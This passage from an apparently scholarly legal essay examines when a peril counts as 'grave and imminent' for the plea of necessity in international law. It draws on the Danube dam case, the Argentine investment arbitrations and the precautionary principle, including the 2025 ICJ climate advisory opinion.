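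Herczegh was much less sure about Dunakiliti, where Hungary feared for the groundwater beneath the Szigetköz. The damage there lay further in the future, and Czechoslovakia's almost finished power plant needed the water. He invoked the maxim that doubts should be resolved in favour of nature, and he noted that money could in theory compensate Czechoslovakia for its losses. Yet despite his strong sympathy for Hungary's case, he called the existence of necessity at Dunakiliti "debatable" and claimed only that the circumstances reduced Hungary's responsibility.

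### Inevitable unless the state acts

Herczegh pointed out that Budapest's wells faced no grave peril without the dam, but that once Hungary had built it, one could no longer speak of a peril, only of grave and permanent damage. Saying that Hungary had stopped too early therefore implied that it should have completed the dam and waited for the wells to dry out. The Court had not discussed this aspect of inevitability.

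In the long-term peril sentence, "inevitable" has to mean inevitable unless the state acts. If a harm will come whatever the state does, breaching an obligation cannot safeguard the interest, and the plea of necessity fails. If "inevitable" had that absolute meaning, the sentence would therefore never apply. Crawford assumed the conditional meaning when he discussed whether the harm would have occurred "otherwise".

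It is less clear what counts as not acting. Suppose that damage to the wells was inevitable if Hungary did nothing, but that Hungary could have prevented it without breaking the treaty by tipping gravel into the river. If "inevitable" meant inevitable despite every lawful remedy, a state that proved inevitability would also have proved that the breach was the only way, and two of the conditions in Article 25 would become one. It is better for a tribunal to assume that the state performs its obligation and takes no protective step, and then to ask whether a lawful step would have worked. The Court did much the same for the stretch of river downstream of Nagymaros, where it supposed that the dam would have created serious risks and then considered Hungary's other means of dealing with them.

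Almost every future harm depends on what people later do, so when the Commission rejects a "contingent" peril, it cannot mean every peril that depends on a later event. It would be sensible to distinguish harm that follows from carrying out the obligation from harm that requires a further decision that nobody has yet made. Erosion below the dam was closer to the first kind, while silting in the reservoir depended partly on how the two states would run the turbines.

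Even that distinction can be hard to make. Herczegh pointed out that the main purpose of the Nagymaros dam was to permit peak-mode operation. He found it contradictory for Czechoslovakia to insist on the dam while Slovakia later said that the two states had never agreed on such operation. If a project's design makes a harmful use likely, a tribunal should not treat that use as a remote possibility merely because officials have not yet signed the operating rules.

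An older example gives some support for looking at the event that sets the harm in motion. When Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas in 1893, it pointed to the imminence of the next hunting season. The season was close, whether or not the seals would have died out that year. But the Court did not say in paragraph 54 that a triggering event could be near enough to make up for the harm itself being distant.

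### The two readings as probabilities

A little notation makes the difference between the readings easier to see. Let H be a harm severe enough to count as grave, and let E be the evidence reasonably available when the state acts. "No action" means that the state performs its obligation and takes no protective step. The quantity that matters is then

p = P(H | no action, E),

the probability of the harm if the state does nothing, judged on the evidence of the time.

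On the strict reading, the probability of harm, p, must be at least 1 − ε, where ε is a very small allowance for doubt. Neither the Court nor the Commission gave a figure for ε. If it were zero, almost no forecast about a river or an economy would meet the standard.

Experts who study the same evidence, E, may arrive at different probabilities, so E may support a range from p(low) to p(high). On the evidence-based reading, the state should show that even p(low) reaches some threshold t, which lies well above a bare possibility but below practical certainty. There is again no official figure for t. Under Crawford's rejected wording, a state would have needed to show only that p(high) was too large to dismiss.

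Under any of these tests, the breach must also make the harm less likely, so P(H | breach, E) has to be clearly lower than p.

Three invented hazards show how the tests come apart.

An island takes all its drinking water from one aquifer. Decades of readings show salt water advancing through the rock, and hydrologists agree that the water has a 95 per cent chance of becoming undrinkable in thirty years unless the island breaks a treaty that lets its neighbour pump from the same aquifer. Under the strict reading, the outcome depends on whether 95 per cent counts as practical certainty. A tribunal that took "inevitable" literally would reject the claim, but one that relied on "sufficiently certain" could accept it. The evidence-based reading gives the island a strong case on likelihood, though a tribunal might still object that thirty years is not proximate. The island would then have to explain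 why it could not use some of that time to negotiate.

The next hazard is a lake held back by loose rock above a mountain town. Studies of many similar lakes give a 10 per cent chance that it will burst within five years and destroy the town. The claim fails on the strict reading, because the town will probably survive the five years even if nobody acts. The evidence-based reading is harder to apply, because excellent evidence shows that the lake is dangerous, but a burst within five years is unlikely. Manton rejects the demand for certainty but still requires a likely peril, and Herczegh's "strong likelihood" would also exclude the lake. The town can succeed only if t is 10 per cent or less, or if proving the danger is enough whatever the probability of harm.

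Finally, suppose a dump of old chemical weapons lies on the seabed near a fishing port. One team of scientists puts the chance of a disastrous leak within ten years at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 50 per cent. The claim clearly fails on the strict reading, but on the evidence-based reading the outcome depends on why the teams disagree. A tribunal should not average the two figures to get about 25 per cent, since this would hide the dispute without adding any evidence. If the higher figure rests on corroded shells that divers have recovered, and the lower one on a model that omits them, the tribunal may have good reason to discard the lower figure. If both teams are guessing, the port's claim rests on little more than worry.

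Disagreement among experts therefore does not by itself defeat a claim of peril. Manton suggests that scientists need not be unanimous and that perhaps not even a majority need support the claim, though he warns that a single dissenting expert is not enough to establish a risk. He thinks Hungary would have failed even without a demand for certainty, because much of its case relied on the lack of evidence about the project's effects rather than on positive evidence of harm. The fishing port's case would have the same weakness if neither team had examined the shells.

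### Is exposure to a risk already a peril?

The town below the lake might also argue that the danger it faces is its exposure to a 10 per cent chance of destruction. It could say that this exposure is real, present and well documented even though the flood is uncertain, so the town has no need to prove that the lake will burst.

In the notation above, the town would argue that the evidence makes it almost certain that p is 0.1, instead of arguing that p is close to 1. Paragraph 54 offers some support for this argument. The Court said that a peril evokes the idea of risk and is distinct from damage, and it quoted the Commission's earlier statement that the peril must have threatened the interest "at the actual time". A town below an unstable lake is under threat today, whether or not the lake ever bursts. The argument also fits the Commission's idea of a clearly established peril with an uncertain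 future.

But this argument would also make tiny, well-measured risks count as established perils. Astronomers might establish with great confidence that an asteroid has a one in a million chance of hitting a city. If exposure were enough, that city would face an established peril, and the requirement that imminence go far beyond possibility would have no effect. One could answer that only substantial chances count, but this brings back the threshold t, and the town must still show why 10 per cent is enough. Whether a greater potential loss should lower that threshold is a separate question.

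The Court's sentence on long-term peril creates a further obstacle for distant harms because it requires the realization of the peril to be certain. Certain exposure to a risk is not enough, since people may be exposed for fifty years and never suffer the harm. If it were enough, the Court would have had no reason to mention realization.

Sometimes the 10 per cent also reflects the observers' ignorance more than the condition of the lake. Suppose that the rock wall will almost certainly fail if it has a core of melting ice and is safe if it does not. A tenth of such lakes have the ice, and nobody has yet drilled into this one. The argument assumes a fixed 10 per cent chance, but a week's drilling would move the figure close to zero or close to one. A town that had time to drill and did not could hardly say that it had established the peril on the evidence reasonably available. If instead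 the wall would fail only in a strong earthquake, and nobody can predict earthquakes over the next five years, more study may leave the figure at about 10 per cent.

In that case the town can reasonably claim to have established a peril, because it can show a real and measured danger to its existence. To show that the peril is imminent, it would still have to persuade a tribunal that a one-in-ten chance within five years is close enough in time and far enough beyond a mere possibility.

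## How have later tribunals judged whether a peril was imminent?

Most later rulings on necessity concern Argentina's financial crisis at the start of this century. Sloane noted in 2012 that almost all the recent investment awards on the plea arose from it. The crisis makes a good test because several tribunals judged the same events under the same treaty. They disagreed about whether Argentina could plead necessity, largely because they differed on how severe the threatened harm had to be.

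### Argentina's two defences

Argentina had let its gas companies calculate their tariffs in US dollars and adjust them in line with American prices. When the economy broke down, the government ended both arrangements under an Emergency Law that took effect on 6 January 2002, and it froze the tariffs. Four American investors in the gas industry, CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra, claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Continental Casualty, whose Argentine subsidiary sold insurance, complained among other things that the government had frozen the subsidiary's dollar deposits and converted them into pesos. Each claim went to a tribunal of arbitrators under the rules of the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID).

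Argentina relied on both the customary plea of necessity and Article XI of the treaty. Under Article XI, the treaty does not preclude measures necessary to maintain public order or to protect a state's "own essential security interests". The article does not contain the words "grave and imminent peril". Some tribunals conflated the two defences, which makes it harder to tell what they decided about customary law.

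### Severe, but short of collapse

The CMS tribunal, which ruled in May 2005, accepted that the crisis was severe. Leading economists had called it catastrophic, though others whom the arbitrators considered equally distinguished had qualified that view. The tribunal thought the situation difficult enough to justify government action to stop it getting worse and to avert "the danger of total economic collapse", but held that the "relative effect" of the crisis did not allow the plea of necessity.

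The tribunal gave hardly any reasons. It did not ask how near or how likely the collapse was, and in discussing the peril it did not mention the International Court of Justice's sentence on long-term peril. Manton cites the passage as an example of arbitrators confusing the gravity of a peril with the importance of the interest at stake.

The tribunal came closer to the question of imminence when it considered Article XI. It said that emergency and necessity might take on a different meaning if economic difficulties, though not catastrophic themselves, were likely to lead to a total breakdown of the economy. A state could then act before a probable disaster arrived. But the tribunal rejected the defence because the crisis "did not result in total economic and social collapse". It added that other countries in crisis had renegotiated or postponed their obligations while keeping their essence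 intact. The tribunal did not decide whether a collapse had been likely in January 2002, only that none had happened. It awarded CMS $133.2 million.

The Enron and Sempra tribunals, which ruled in May and September 2007, were stricter still. Both accepted that an economic crisis could in principle threaten an essential interest, but held that this one had not threatened the very existence of the state and its independence. According to Manton, they considered this enough to defeat the plea. On this view imminence hardly matters, because very few economic disasters would end a country's existence, however soon they came. In a passage reproduced in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), the Sempra tribunal justified its caution by saying that without very strict conditions, states could use necessity to escape any international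 obligation.

ICSID committees, which can annul an award on limited grounds, set aside both the Sempra and Enron awards in the summer of 2010. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* reports that the Sempra committee found that the tribunal had failed to apply the applicable law. The Enron committee found that the tribunal had not fully applied the elements of either defence. Its questions concerned the "only way" condition and the state's own contribution, so the annulments weaken the two awards as precedents but do not provide a better account of imminence.

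### LG&E and the seventeen months of necessity

In October 2006, after the CMS award but before the other two, the LG&E tribunal reached the opposite conclusion. It held that Argentina was in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and did not have to pay for breaches of the treaty between those dates.

The tribunal described the peril in far more detail than the CMS tribunal had. In the last quarter of 2001 the central bank lost 11 billion dollars, or 40 per cent of its liquid reserves, and the banks lost a quarter of their deposits. By the end of December the main share index had fallen by 60 per cent. Unemployment was nearly 25 per cent, almost half the population lived in poverty, and a quarter could not afford enough food to live on. Hospitals ran short of basic supplies. Tens of people died in looting and riots, and the president resigned on 20 December. The tribunal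 concluded that these conditions threatened the total collapse of the government and the state. It compared the severity of such a crisis to that of a military invasion.

The ICSID decision in LG&E also briefly discusses peril in customary law. The arbitrators linked necessity to prevention, since the state is protecting itself against the risk of future damage. Drawing on the International Law Commission's rapporteurs, they said that the danger must be objectively established and not merely thought possible, and that it is imminent if it "will soon occur". They left out the qualification about long-term peril, so their definition of imminence is narrower than the Court's. Yet they did not require Argentina to prove that the state would certainly have collapsed, or even put a figure on the risk. They inferred the danger from the damage that had already occurred and how quickly things were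 getting worse.

The starting date shows that this reasoning gives little help to a government that acts early. The tribunal noted that unemployment and poverty had been rising since 1998, but said they became intolerable only in December 2001. It left Argentina liable for any breach before 1 December. A government that broke its promises to investors in 2000 because it foresaw where the economy was heading would therefore have had to pay.

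The tribunal observed that Argentina had spent more time under declared emergencies than outside them since 1901, and that Congress had repeatedly extended the Emergency Law. The arbitrators therefore distinguished the legal emergency from the real one and said that a state claiming necessity would have to prove serious public disorder. Riots and bank runs fit that condition, but it would be very hard to meet for a danger that had not yet produced any visible harm.

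The decision was Argentina's clearest success, but it is also weaker authority on custom than it first appears. The tribunal excused Argentina under Article XI and said that its analysis of the customary plea supported that result but did not "alone" establish the defence.

### Which disaster counts?

The CMS and LG&E tribunals disagreed less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both thought the crisis was severe and saw a danger that it would get much worse. Their disagreement can be expressed in terms of p, the probability of a grave harm if the state takes no action, because p depends on which harm is meant. By December 2001, p was close to 1 for mass poverty and the breakdown of essential services, since much of this was already happening. It was much lower for the end of the Argentine state, and perhaps nobody could have estimated it with any confidence.

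A tribunal can therefore make a peril look certain or remote by choosing which harm to consider. The LG&E tribunal chose more sensibly, because an interest can be essential without the state's survival depending on it. But it made this point less clear by repeatedly speaking of a threat to Argentina's existence. It could have said more clearly that hunger and the loss of medical care were grave harms in themselves, and that the state could act to stop them spreading whether or not the state was in danger.

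The tribunals also disagreed about when the crisis was at its worst. The LG&E tribunal said that the economic, political and social crises peaked in December 2001. The September 2008 ICSID award in Continental Casualty puts the peak in the second half of 2002, when more than half the population lived below the poverty line. If that is right, the government passed its Emergency Law several months before the worst of the harm. A few months is not the long term, but a tribunal that accepts such a measure cannot be using "imminent" to mean that the worst must be only days away.

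### What Continental Casualty decided

The Continental Casualty tribunal considered Article XI first because it might then not need to decide the customary plea. It also distinguished the two defences more clearly than earlier tribunals had, following the committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007. If a measure falls within Article XI, the treaty's obligations do not apply to it, so the state has not broken the treaty. Article 25 of the ILC Articles becomes relevant only after a breach, which it may excuse.

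The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports in its summary of the case that the tribunal accepted Argentina's defence under Article XI. The arbitrators interpreted "necessary" using World Trade Organization law rather than Article 25.

The tribunal accepted Argentina's defence under Article XI without requiring the country to have totally collapsed first. It found that democratic institutions had continued to function, that the government had not suspended civil liberties, and that businesses had kept operating without state interference. After the government supported the financial system, there were no major bank failures like those in earlier Argentine crises.

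Customary law may not excuse as much as Article XI does. The United States and Argentina both agreed to Article XI of their investment treaty, and each accepted that the other might put public order ahead of protecting investors. But a state that pleads necessity under customary law may shift a loss onto a country that never agreed to bear it. Article XI also does not require the peril to be imminent, so a tribunal can find a measure necessary for public order without deciding how soon disaster would have struck.

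The United Nations volume records that the Sempra tribunal, by contrast, thought the customary conditions helped to determine when a state could use Article XI, because the treaty did not define essential security interests. If that were correct, we could learn more about custom from a finding under the clause. But the annulment committee objected to the award, so the award is a poor basis for that argument.

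The reasoning in Continental Casualty that a state need not wait for a collapse before acting also fits customary law, because the Court had already distinguished a peril from actual damage. But a state pleading customary necessity must still show that the collapse was near, or at least certain and inevitable, which Article XI does not require.

### Judging a forecast after the event

Arbitrators normally rule years after a government has acted, when they know how things turned out. They are supposed to judge the peril on the evidence available at the time, but hindsight influenced some of the tribunals in the Argentine cases.

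The Continental Casualty tribunal found that Argentina's constitutional order had survived, and remarked that this "is apparent now" but "certainly could not be assumed in late 2001 and 2002". The CMS tribunal, by contrast, counted it against Argentina that total collapse had not followed. Taken literally, this reasoning would make it harder for a government to prove that a peril was imminent if its measures worked than if they failed, because preventing a disaster would remove the best evidence that it was coming.

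A hypothetical example shows how little an averted disaster may prove. Suppose arbitrators initially think a country was equally likely to have been on the brink of collapse or only in a bad recession. If it was on the brink, the chance of collapse was 80 per cent without emergency measures and 20 per cent with them. If it was in a recession, the chance was 5 per cent either way. The government took the measures, and the country survived.

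By Bayes' rule, the probability that the country had been on the brink is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

It has fallen only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the government had done nothing and the country had survived anyway, the figure would have dropped to about 17 per cent. The better the measures work, the less a tribunal can learn about the original danger from the country's survival.

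An investor could reply that the measures made no difference, in which case the country's survival would be strong evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. Continental Casualty argued something similar, saying that Argentina had recovered in spite of the government's measures. The tribunal noted that economists were divided. Professor Calomiris thought that converting dollar debts into pesos had helped to reverse the decline, while another study found that many of the early measures had failed to stabilise the economy and had made the crisis harder to resolve. Higher world prices for grain and soybeans also helped the recovery. Arbitrators would have to decide whether the measures had helped before they could infer much from Argentina's survival.

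Even then, the arbitrators would have learned whether the danger was real, not whether the government had established it when it acted. Later events are more useful as a reason to re-examine the original forecast. If a predicted bank failure never came, for instance, arbitrators might check whether officials had ignored figures they already had showing that the bank was solvent. If so, the forecast would have been faulty on the evidence available at the time.

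The same rule should apply to evidence that helps the state. Argentina could not use the poverty figures for late 2002 to prove what it knew in January, but it could use the earlier figures that had indicated the same trend.

### Who has to prove the peril?

A state that pleads necessity must in principle prove every condition. In CMS, the investor argued that Argentina had not met the heavy burden of proof that the Court had imposed on Hungary. The tribunal did not expressly endorse that description, but its approach had much the same effect. When economists disagreed, it observed that such situations come "in many shades of grey" and declined to excuse the breach.

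The LG&E tribunal was more favorable to Argentina. It required evidence of the danger itself and found plenty. It also held that the investors "have not proved" that Argentina had helped to cause the crisis. The CMS tribunal had examined the same history, from an earlier crisis in the 1980s to the government policies of the 1990s, and found that Argentina's contribution was substantial. The tribunals may have differed partly because they expected different parties to supply the proof.

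The ordinary rule, which Manton applies to every condition, seems better in practice than the LG&E approach. It would be odd if a foreign gas company had to prove why a country's economy had failed before a tribunal could reject the plea. The LG&E approach does have some merit, because Article 25 lists a state's contribution as a separate bar to the plea, and a tribunal could reasonably ask the party alleging contribution to prove it.

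The LG&E arbitrators also wrote that the existence of a serious and imminent threat had "in principle" been left to the state's own judgment, although the Commission's conditions reduced that freedom. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the invoking state is not the sole judge. The inconsistency made little difference to the result, because the arbitrators rejected Argentina's argument that under Article XI they could review only whether it had acted in good faith, and they examined the economic evidence themselves.

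Neither the CMS nor the LG&E tribunal specified a numerical probability of collapse that Argentina had to prove. By the time Argentina passed the Emergency Law, it could point to a run on its banks and riots, so it did not have to rely on theory alone. A government worried about a danger that has not yet done any damage would have to rely far more on forecasts, and the Argentine awards give little guidance on how good those forecasts must be.

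### Has any tribunal accepted a distant peril?

Argentina's crisis was already under way when the government acted, so the tribunals did not have to decide whether a distant peril could be imminent. They neither confirmed nor rejected the Court's suggestion that a remote harm might count if it is certain and inevitable. A government facing such a harm could cite LG&E for the link between necessity and prevention, but its opponent would cite the same tribunal's definition of imminence and its refusal to excuse anything done before December 2001.

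Other cases add little on imminence. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea heard a dispute over Guinea's attempt to apply its customs laws in waters beyond its territorial sea. It set out the conditions of necessity from the Court's 1997 judgment without using the sentence on long-term peril. The Court considered necessity again in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, but it was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests, so it did not need to decide how near or certain the danger was.

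The most relevant energy case is Total v. Argentina, decided in December 2010. Manton reports that the tribunal accepted that, during a shortage, diverting gas from export to domestic users could "in the abstract" protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. That remark concerns a danger that is already present, so it does not help a state that cuts exports because its gas fields may run low in twenty years.

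There is reasonable evidence that no tribunal had relied on the Court's sentence to accept a distant peril by the mid-2010s. The United Nations collected decisions up to January 2010 that refer to the ILC Articles. Its extracts from the law of the sea case, the advisory opinion and the CMS, LG&E and Sempra rulings contain no such finding. Manton, writing in 2016, thought that no court or tribunal had considered imminent peril more closely than the Court did in its 1997 judgment, and he cited no later ruling that accepted a distant one.

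That evidence has gaps. The United Nations printed only extracts and left out the parties' arguments and the judges' separate opinions. It also included only decisions that used the ILC Articles as a basis for the ruling or as a statement of existing law, so a tribunal that weighed a distant danger without citing them would not appear. Both surveys are too old to cover disputes over pandemic, energy or environmental measures since 2020, so a more recent tribunal may have accepted a distant peril.

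## Does the precautionary principle lower the threshold?

Tribunals have added little to the Court's 1997 account of distant peril, but environmental law has changed a good deal since. States now broadly accept the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. A government that fears an uncertain disaster might therefore argue that it no longer has to prove its peril as firmly as Hungary had to.

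### A duty to act and permission to breach

States adopted the best-known version of the principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference in June 1992. It calls on them to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", they may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

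*Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy 2022) distinguishes prevention, which deals with harms already identified, from precaution, which deals with uncertainty. Precaution works rather like insurance, because a state accepts a modest loss now to guard against an enormous one that may never come. Scientists first work out what the hazard is, how it would do damage, who would be exposed and how large the risk is. Politicians then decide how much risk to accept, which the European Commission in 2000 called "an eminently political responsibility".

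Under Principle 15, uncertainty about a danger does not excuse a state's delay in addressing it. This is compatible with the Danube case, where an uncertain danger did not excuse a breach, because Principle 15 concerns what a state must do about a danger, while the case concerned what a state may do to another state because of one.

In the invented case of the city below the cracked dam, a one in a hundred chance of collapse may well oblige the upstream state to inspect its dam and warn the city, but it doesn't follow that the city may close the river to that state's barges. Let d be the probability at which a duty to take care begins and let t, as before, be the probability that necessity requires. If d were 1 per cent and t were 50 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of collapse would put the upstream state under a duty but would not excuse the city for breaking the treaty. Neither the Court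 nor the Rio Declaration gives such figures, but the two rules don't require d and t to be equal.

There are good reasons for the threshold to be higher for a plea of necessity than for a duty of care. A duty of care can grow with the danger, from a study when the risk is small to expensive repairs when it is large. A plea of necessity either excuses the breach or fails, and if it succeeds, the affected state bears a loss it did not agree to. A government that spends its own money on precautions also answers to its own citizens for the level of risk it accepts, but one that breaks a treaty chooses that level for foreigners who have no say in it.

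The precautionary principle has its own threshold, since it applies only once somebody has identified a threat. States have never settled exactly where that threshold lies. Nagy lists several questions that were still open in the 2000s, including how much risk triggers the principle and whether it requires a complete halt or only an effort to reduce the uncertainty. The second question mattered a great deal to Hungary, which had stopped building.

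### How Hungary and Slovakia argued about precaution

Nagy was one of Hungary's counsel in the case and says he fully identifies with its position, but he quotes both sides' pleadings at length. Hungary invoked the precautionary principle less than two years after the Rio conference, arguing that a causal link "may be assumed in certain situations" without scientific certainty. It also argued that a state whose activities were likely to damage a neighbour's environment had to prove they would not, or else modify or abandon them.

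Hungary openly used this argument to claim that Czechoslovakia had failed to investigate the dams' effects. When Hungary defended its own decision to stop work, it discussed at length the danger of irreversible harm under scientific uncertainty, but it kept to the established conditions of necessity and did not ask the Court to replace them with precaution.

Slovakia replied that precaution was not a rule of general international law. It argued that the principle amounted to due diligence, the care that a responsible government takes, and that Slovakia had taken that care. It accused Hungary of believing that the "mere incantation" of likely harm would force Slovakia to disprove it.

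The two sides later came closer to agreeing on the principle. Hungary claimed only that there was strong evidence that states were coming to accept it, and said it had relied on the principle to seek a scientific re-examination of the project. At the hearings in 1997, Slovakia's counsel, Professor McCaffrey, accepted that a credible threat of serious or irreversible damage calls for cost-effective measures even if the damage is uncertain, but he denied that the facts showed such a threat. Hungary answered that the most cost-effective measures in 1989 had been to carry out further studies and avoid irreversible steps, such as damming the river at Dunakiliti.

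Hungary and Slovakia still disagreed about how the principle affected their 1977 treaty. Hungary was willing to give it priority over the treaty as a later rule of equal rank, while Slovakia thought the principle could only help to interpret the treaty.

The Court decided none of this. Nagy quotes James Crawford, who found the Court's silence surprising because the parties had agreed on what the principle meant. Crawford also observed that the Court's account of necessity touched on aspects of precaution "without either approving or applying it". Nagy is more critical and thinks the Court considered only perils that were certain to materialise and ignored those that were uncertain but possible. That is a fair objection to the strict reading of the judgment, but it is weaker against the evidence-based reading, which allows some uncertainty about the outcome.

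The principle probably would not have saved Hungary's plea. Nagy says that Hungary wanted to reduce the uncertainty, not to abandon the project. This describes the first suspension in May 1989 well, but not the decision in October to abandon the Nagymaros dam. Nagy also says that both countries would have borne the costs of waiting, but Czechoslovakia had not agreed to bear its share.

A further difficulty is that a court judging what Hungary did in 1989 would have had very little law on precaution to apply. States adopted the Rio Declaration three years after Hungary stopped work. Nagy traces the demand for precaution to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and suggests that the first multilateral treaty to mention precautionary measures may have been the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

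### Judge Weeramantry and the principle of caution

The Court's vice-president, Christopher Weeramantry, came closer to the language of precaution than the judgment did. He wrote in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Weeramantry* that Hungary's contentions "could well have proved conclusive" if the possibility of environmental harm had been the only consideration. On its own, this looks like a much lower threshold than the Court's, which requires imminence to go far beyond possibility.

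But Weeramantry wrote this to explain why the Court had to balance environmental protection against economic development, including the more than two billion dollars that Slovakia and its predecessor had spent on the project. He did not analyse the plea of necessity or the precautionary principle, and he did not suggest that a merely possible harm could be a grave and imminent peril.

He did refer to a "general principle of caution" and treated environmental impact assessment as one application of it. He argued that the states involved in a large project must keep assessing its effects for as long as it operates, because no study done beforehand can identify every danger. He would have read this duty into any treaty likely to have a significant effect on the environment, and he wanted states to apply current environmental standards rather than those in force when they signed.

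This kind of caution affects how states carry out a treaty. It may require them to change a project, in which case the change is part of performing the treaty and needs no excuse. It gives much less support to a state that stops performing altogether, because continuous monitoring is another way to deal with harm that builds up slowly.

Weeramantry also thought that Hungary's conduct met all the requirements of estoppel, a rule that prevents a party from going back on a position that another party has relied on. Hungary had approved the project again as late as October 1988 and had watched Czechoslovakia spend heavily on it. Yet he doubted that rules designed for fairness between two litigants should decide cases of far-reaching and irreversible environmental damage. He wrote that such procedures might need reconsideration if a case arose of "the imminence of serious or catastrophic environmental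 danger", especially to people outside the dispute. A government could quote this passage to support a more flexible approach to catastrophe, but Weeramantry was raising a problem for future courts, and he still described the danger as imminent.

### The Russian fur seals

A century before the Rio conference, Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas and defended the ban as both necessary and precautionary. No state had jurisdiction there, and no international rules limited the hunting.

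In February 1893 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador of the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures" and stressed their "essentially precautionary character". The International Law Commission later included the episode among its examples of necessity. It identified the natural environment as the essential interest and the extermination of the seals as the peril.

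The danger was pressing because the hunting season was approaching. An agreement with Britain might have come too late to prevent the killing, which could not be undone. Russia said it was willing to conclude a longer-term agreement, so its ban was a stopgap.

The controversy helps a state that can point to a trigger as near as that hunting season, but it helps much less if the state does not know whether there is any danger. Nobody needed advanced science to see that unrestricted hunting could destroy a seal population. The minister seems to have used "precautionary" to mean that Russia was acting before the harm occurred, not that it was uncertain about the cause.

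British lawyers had used the word "precaution" in much the same way about the *Caroline*, an American vessel that carried recruits and military supplies to rebels in Canada. British forces entered United States territory in 1837 and destroyed the ship, and counsel consulted by the British government called the attack "absolutely necessary as a measure of precaution". That description did not earn Britain a more lenient test from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who demanded proof of a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

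Neither dispute produced a ruling on what the invoking state had to prove. The Commission also applied its own categories to the fur seal dispute more than a hundred years after it arose. The case shows that a government can plausibly describe a measure as both precautionary and necessary, but it does not show that precaution makes necessity easier to prove.

More institutions would also constrain a state in Russia's position today. In 1994 Canada declared that fish stocks on the Grand Banks were "threatened with extinction", and the following year its officials seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas. A regional organisation already regulated fishing there, though Canada considered its measures ineffective. Spain denied that concern for conservation could justify the seizure. The International Court of Justice held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided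 whether Canada had faced a peril or whether it should have kept working through the regional body.

### What the Court said about climate change in 2025

Nagy wrote in 2022 that the Court had never referred to precaution in its own findings. The Court first did so on 23 July 2025, in its advisory opinion on states' obligations in respect of climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but they carry considerable authority as statements of the law.

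The Court's own summary in the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) says that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger this duty. In assessing that risk, the Court considered both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. States must then act with due diligence, and the precautionary principle guides them in deciding how much care this requires.

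In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, a working paper on the opinion, Foster explains that the required care varies with scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and urgency. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" and added that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to "refrain from or delay taking actions of prevention".

Under this duty, a state may have to act on a less likely harm if it would be very serious. Article 25 does not weigh severity against probability in this way, so a state that proves a peril is exceptionally grave must still prove that it is imminent.

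The Court drew mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and treated them as the best available science. Foster notes that the panel had very high confidence in some of the central findings. The Court was therefore not relying on precaution to make up for weak evidence, and its opinion gives little guidance on how far precaution can help a state whose experts have only a plausible theory.

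Precaution also applies to protective measures. The Court expected states to use "prudence and caution" when technologies for limiting climate harm pose further risks, and to share information if a measure might harm other countries. Foster takes this as a warning against unilateral action, which could include solar radiation management (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). A state that broke a treaty to carry out such a scheme could cite precaution to justify acting, but its neighbours could also cite it against the scheme.

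No heading in the opinion's table of contents mentions necessity or any other circumstance that excuses a breach. The part on legal consequences has headings for attribution, causation, stopping the wrongful conduct and making reparation. This fits the UN General Assembly's request, which asked what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they cause significant harm, but not when a state may break some other obligation to protect the climate. The opinion is strong authority for a demanding duty to prevent harm, but it gives little reason to think the Court has relaxed its 1997 test for necessity.

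### Low risks of disaster beyond national borders

A month after the Court's opinion, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, went further than the Court in defining risk. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The rules define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of disastrous impacts", even over the long term.

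A remote chance of catastrophe can be enough to trigger duties under the Institute's rules. States must assess the risk, notify all other states if the assessment confirms it, and consult them about preventive measures. If an activity may pose a risk of serious or irreversible harm, due diligence also includes appropriate precautionary measures.

The Institute says that any state may take action to make others comply, but only "in conformity with international law". A government that wants to break a treaty because of a small chance of disaster needs a legal ground beyond that clause. If it relies on necessity, it must satisfy the conditions of Article 25.

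These procedural duties may even make necessity harder to plead. Co-operation with other states counts as an alternative to breach, so the more chances a government has to gather information and consult, the harder it is to argue that breaking the obligation was the only way. A government that skipped its own risk assessment would have a particularly weak case.

### Could precaution help to establish a peril?

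Since 1997, states and tribunals have developed ways of deciding when a risk is serious enough to require action. A government could still use these developments to argue about evidence, because the Commission's commentary tolerates some uncertainty about the future. According to Nagy, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal advised in 2011 that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must not disregard "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence about the possible harm is insufficient.

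If a careful assessment shows a serious threat and obliges governments to take precautions, it would be odd for a tribunal to dismiss it as mere apprehension when a state relies on it to plead necessity. The Court also told Hungary and Slovakia in 1997 to take new environmental norms into account in carrying out their treaty. A tribunal could likewise consider modern methods of risk assessment when it decides whether a state has established a peril.

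This argument is persuasive up to a point. It gives tribunals a practical way to distinguish a well-founded danger from a vague fear, and it partly revives Crawford's proposal that a state might rely on a proper risk assessment. But "plausible indications" may be a sensible reason to start monitoring a mine and still fall well short of establishing a peril that goes far beyond mere possibility.

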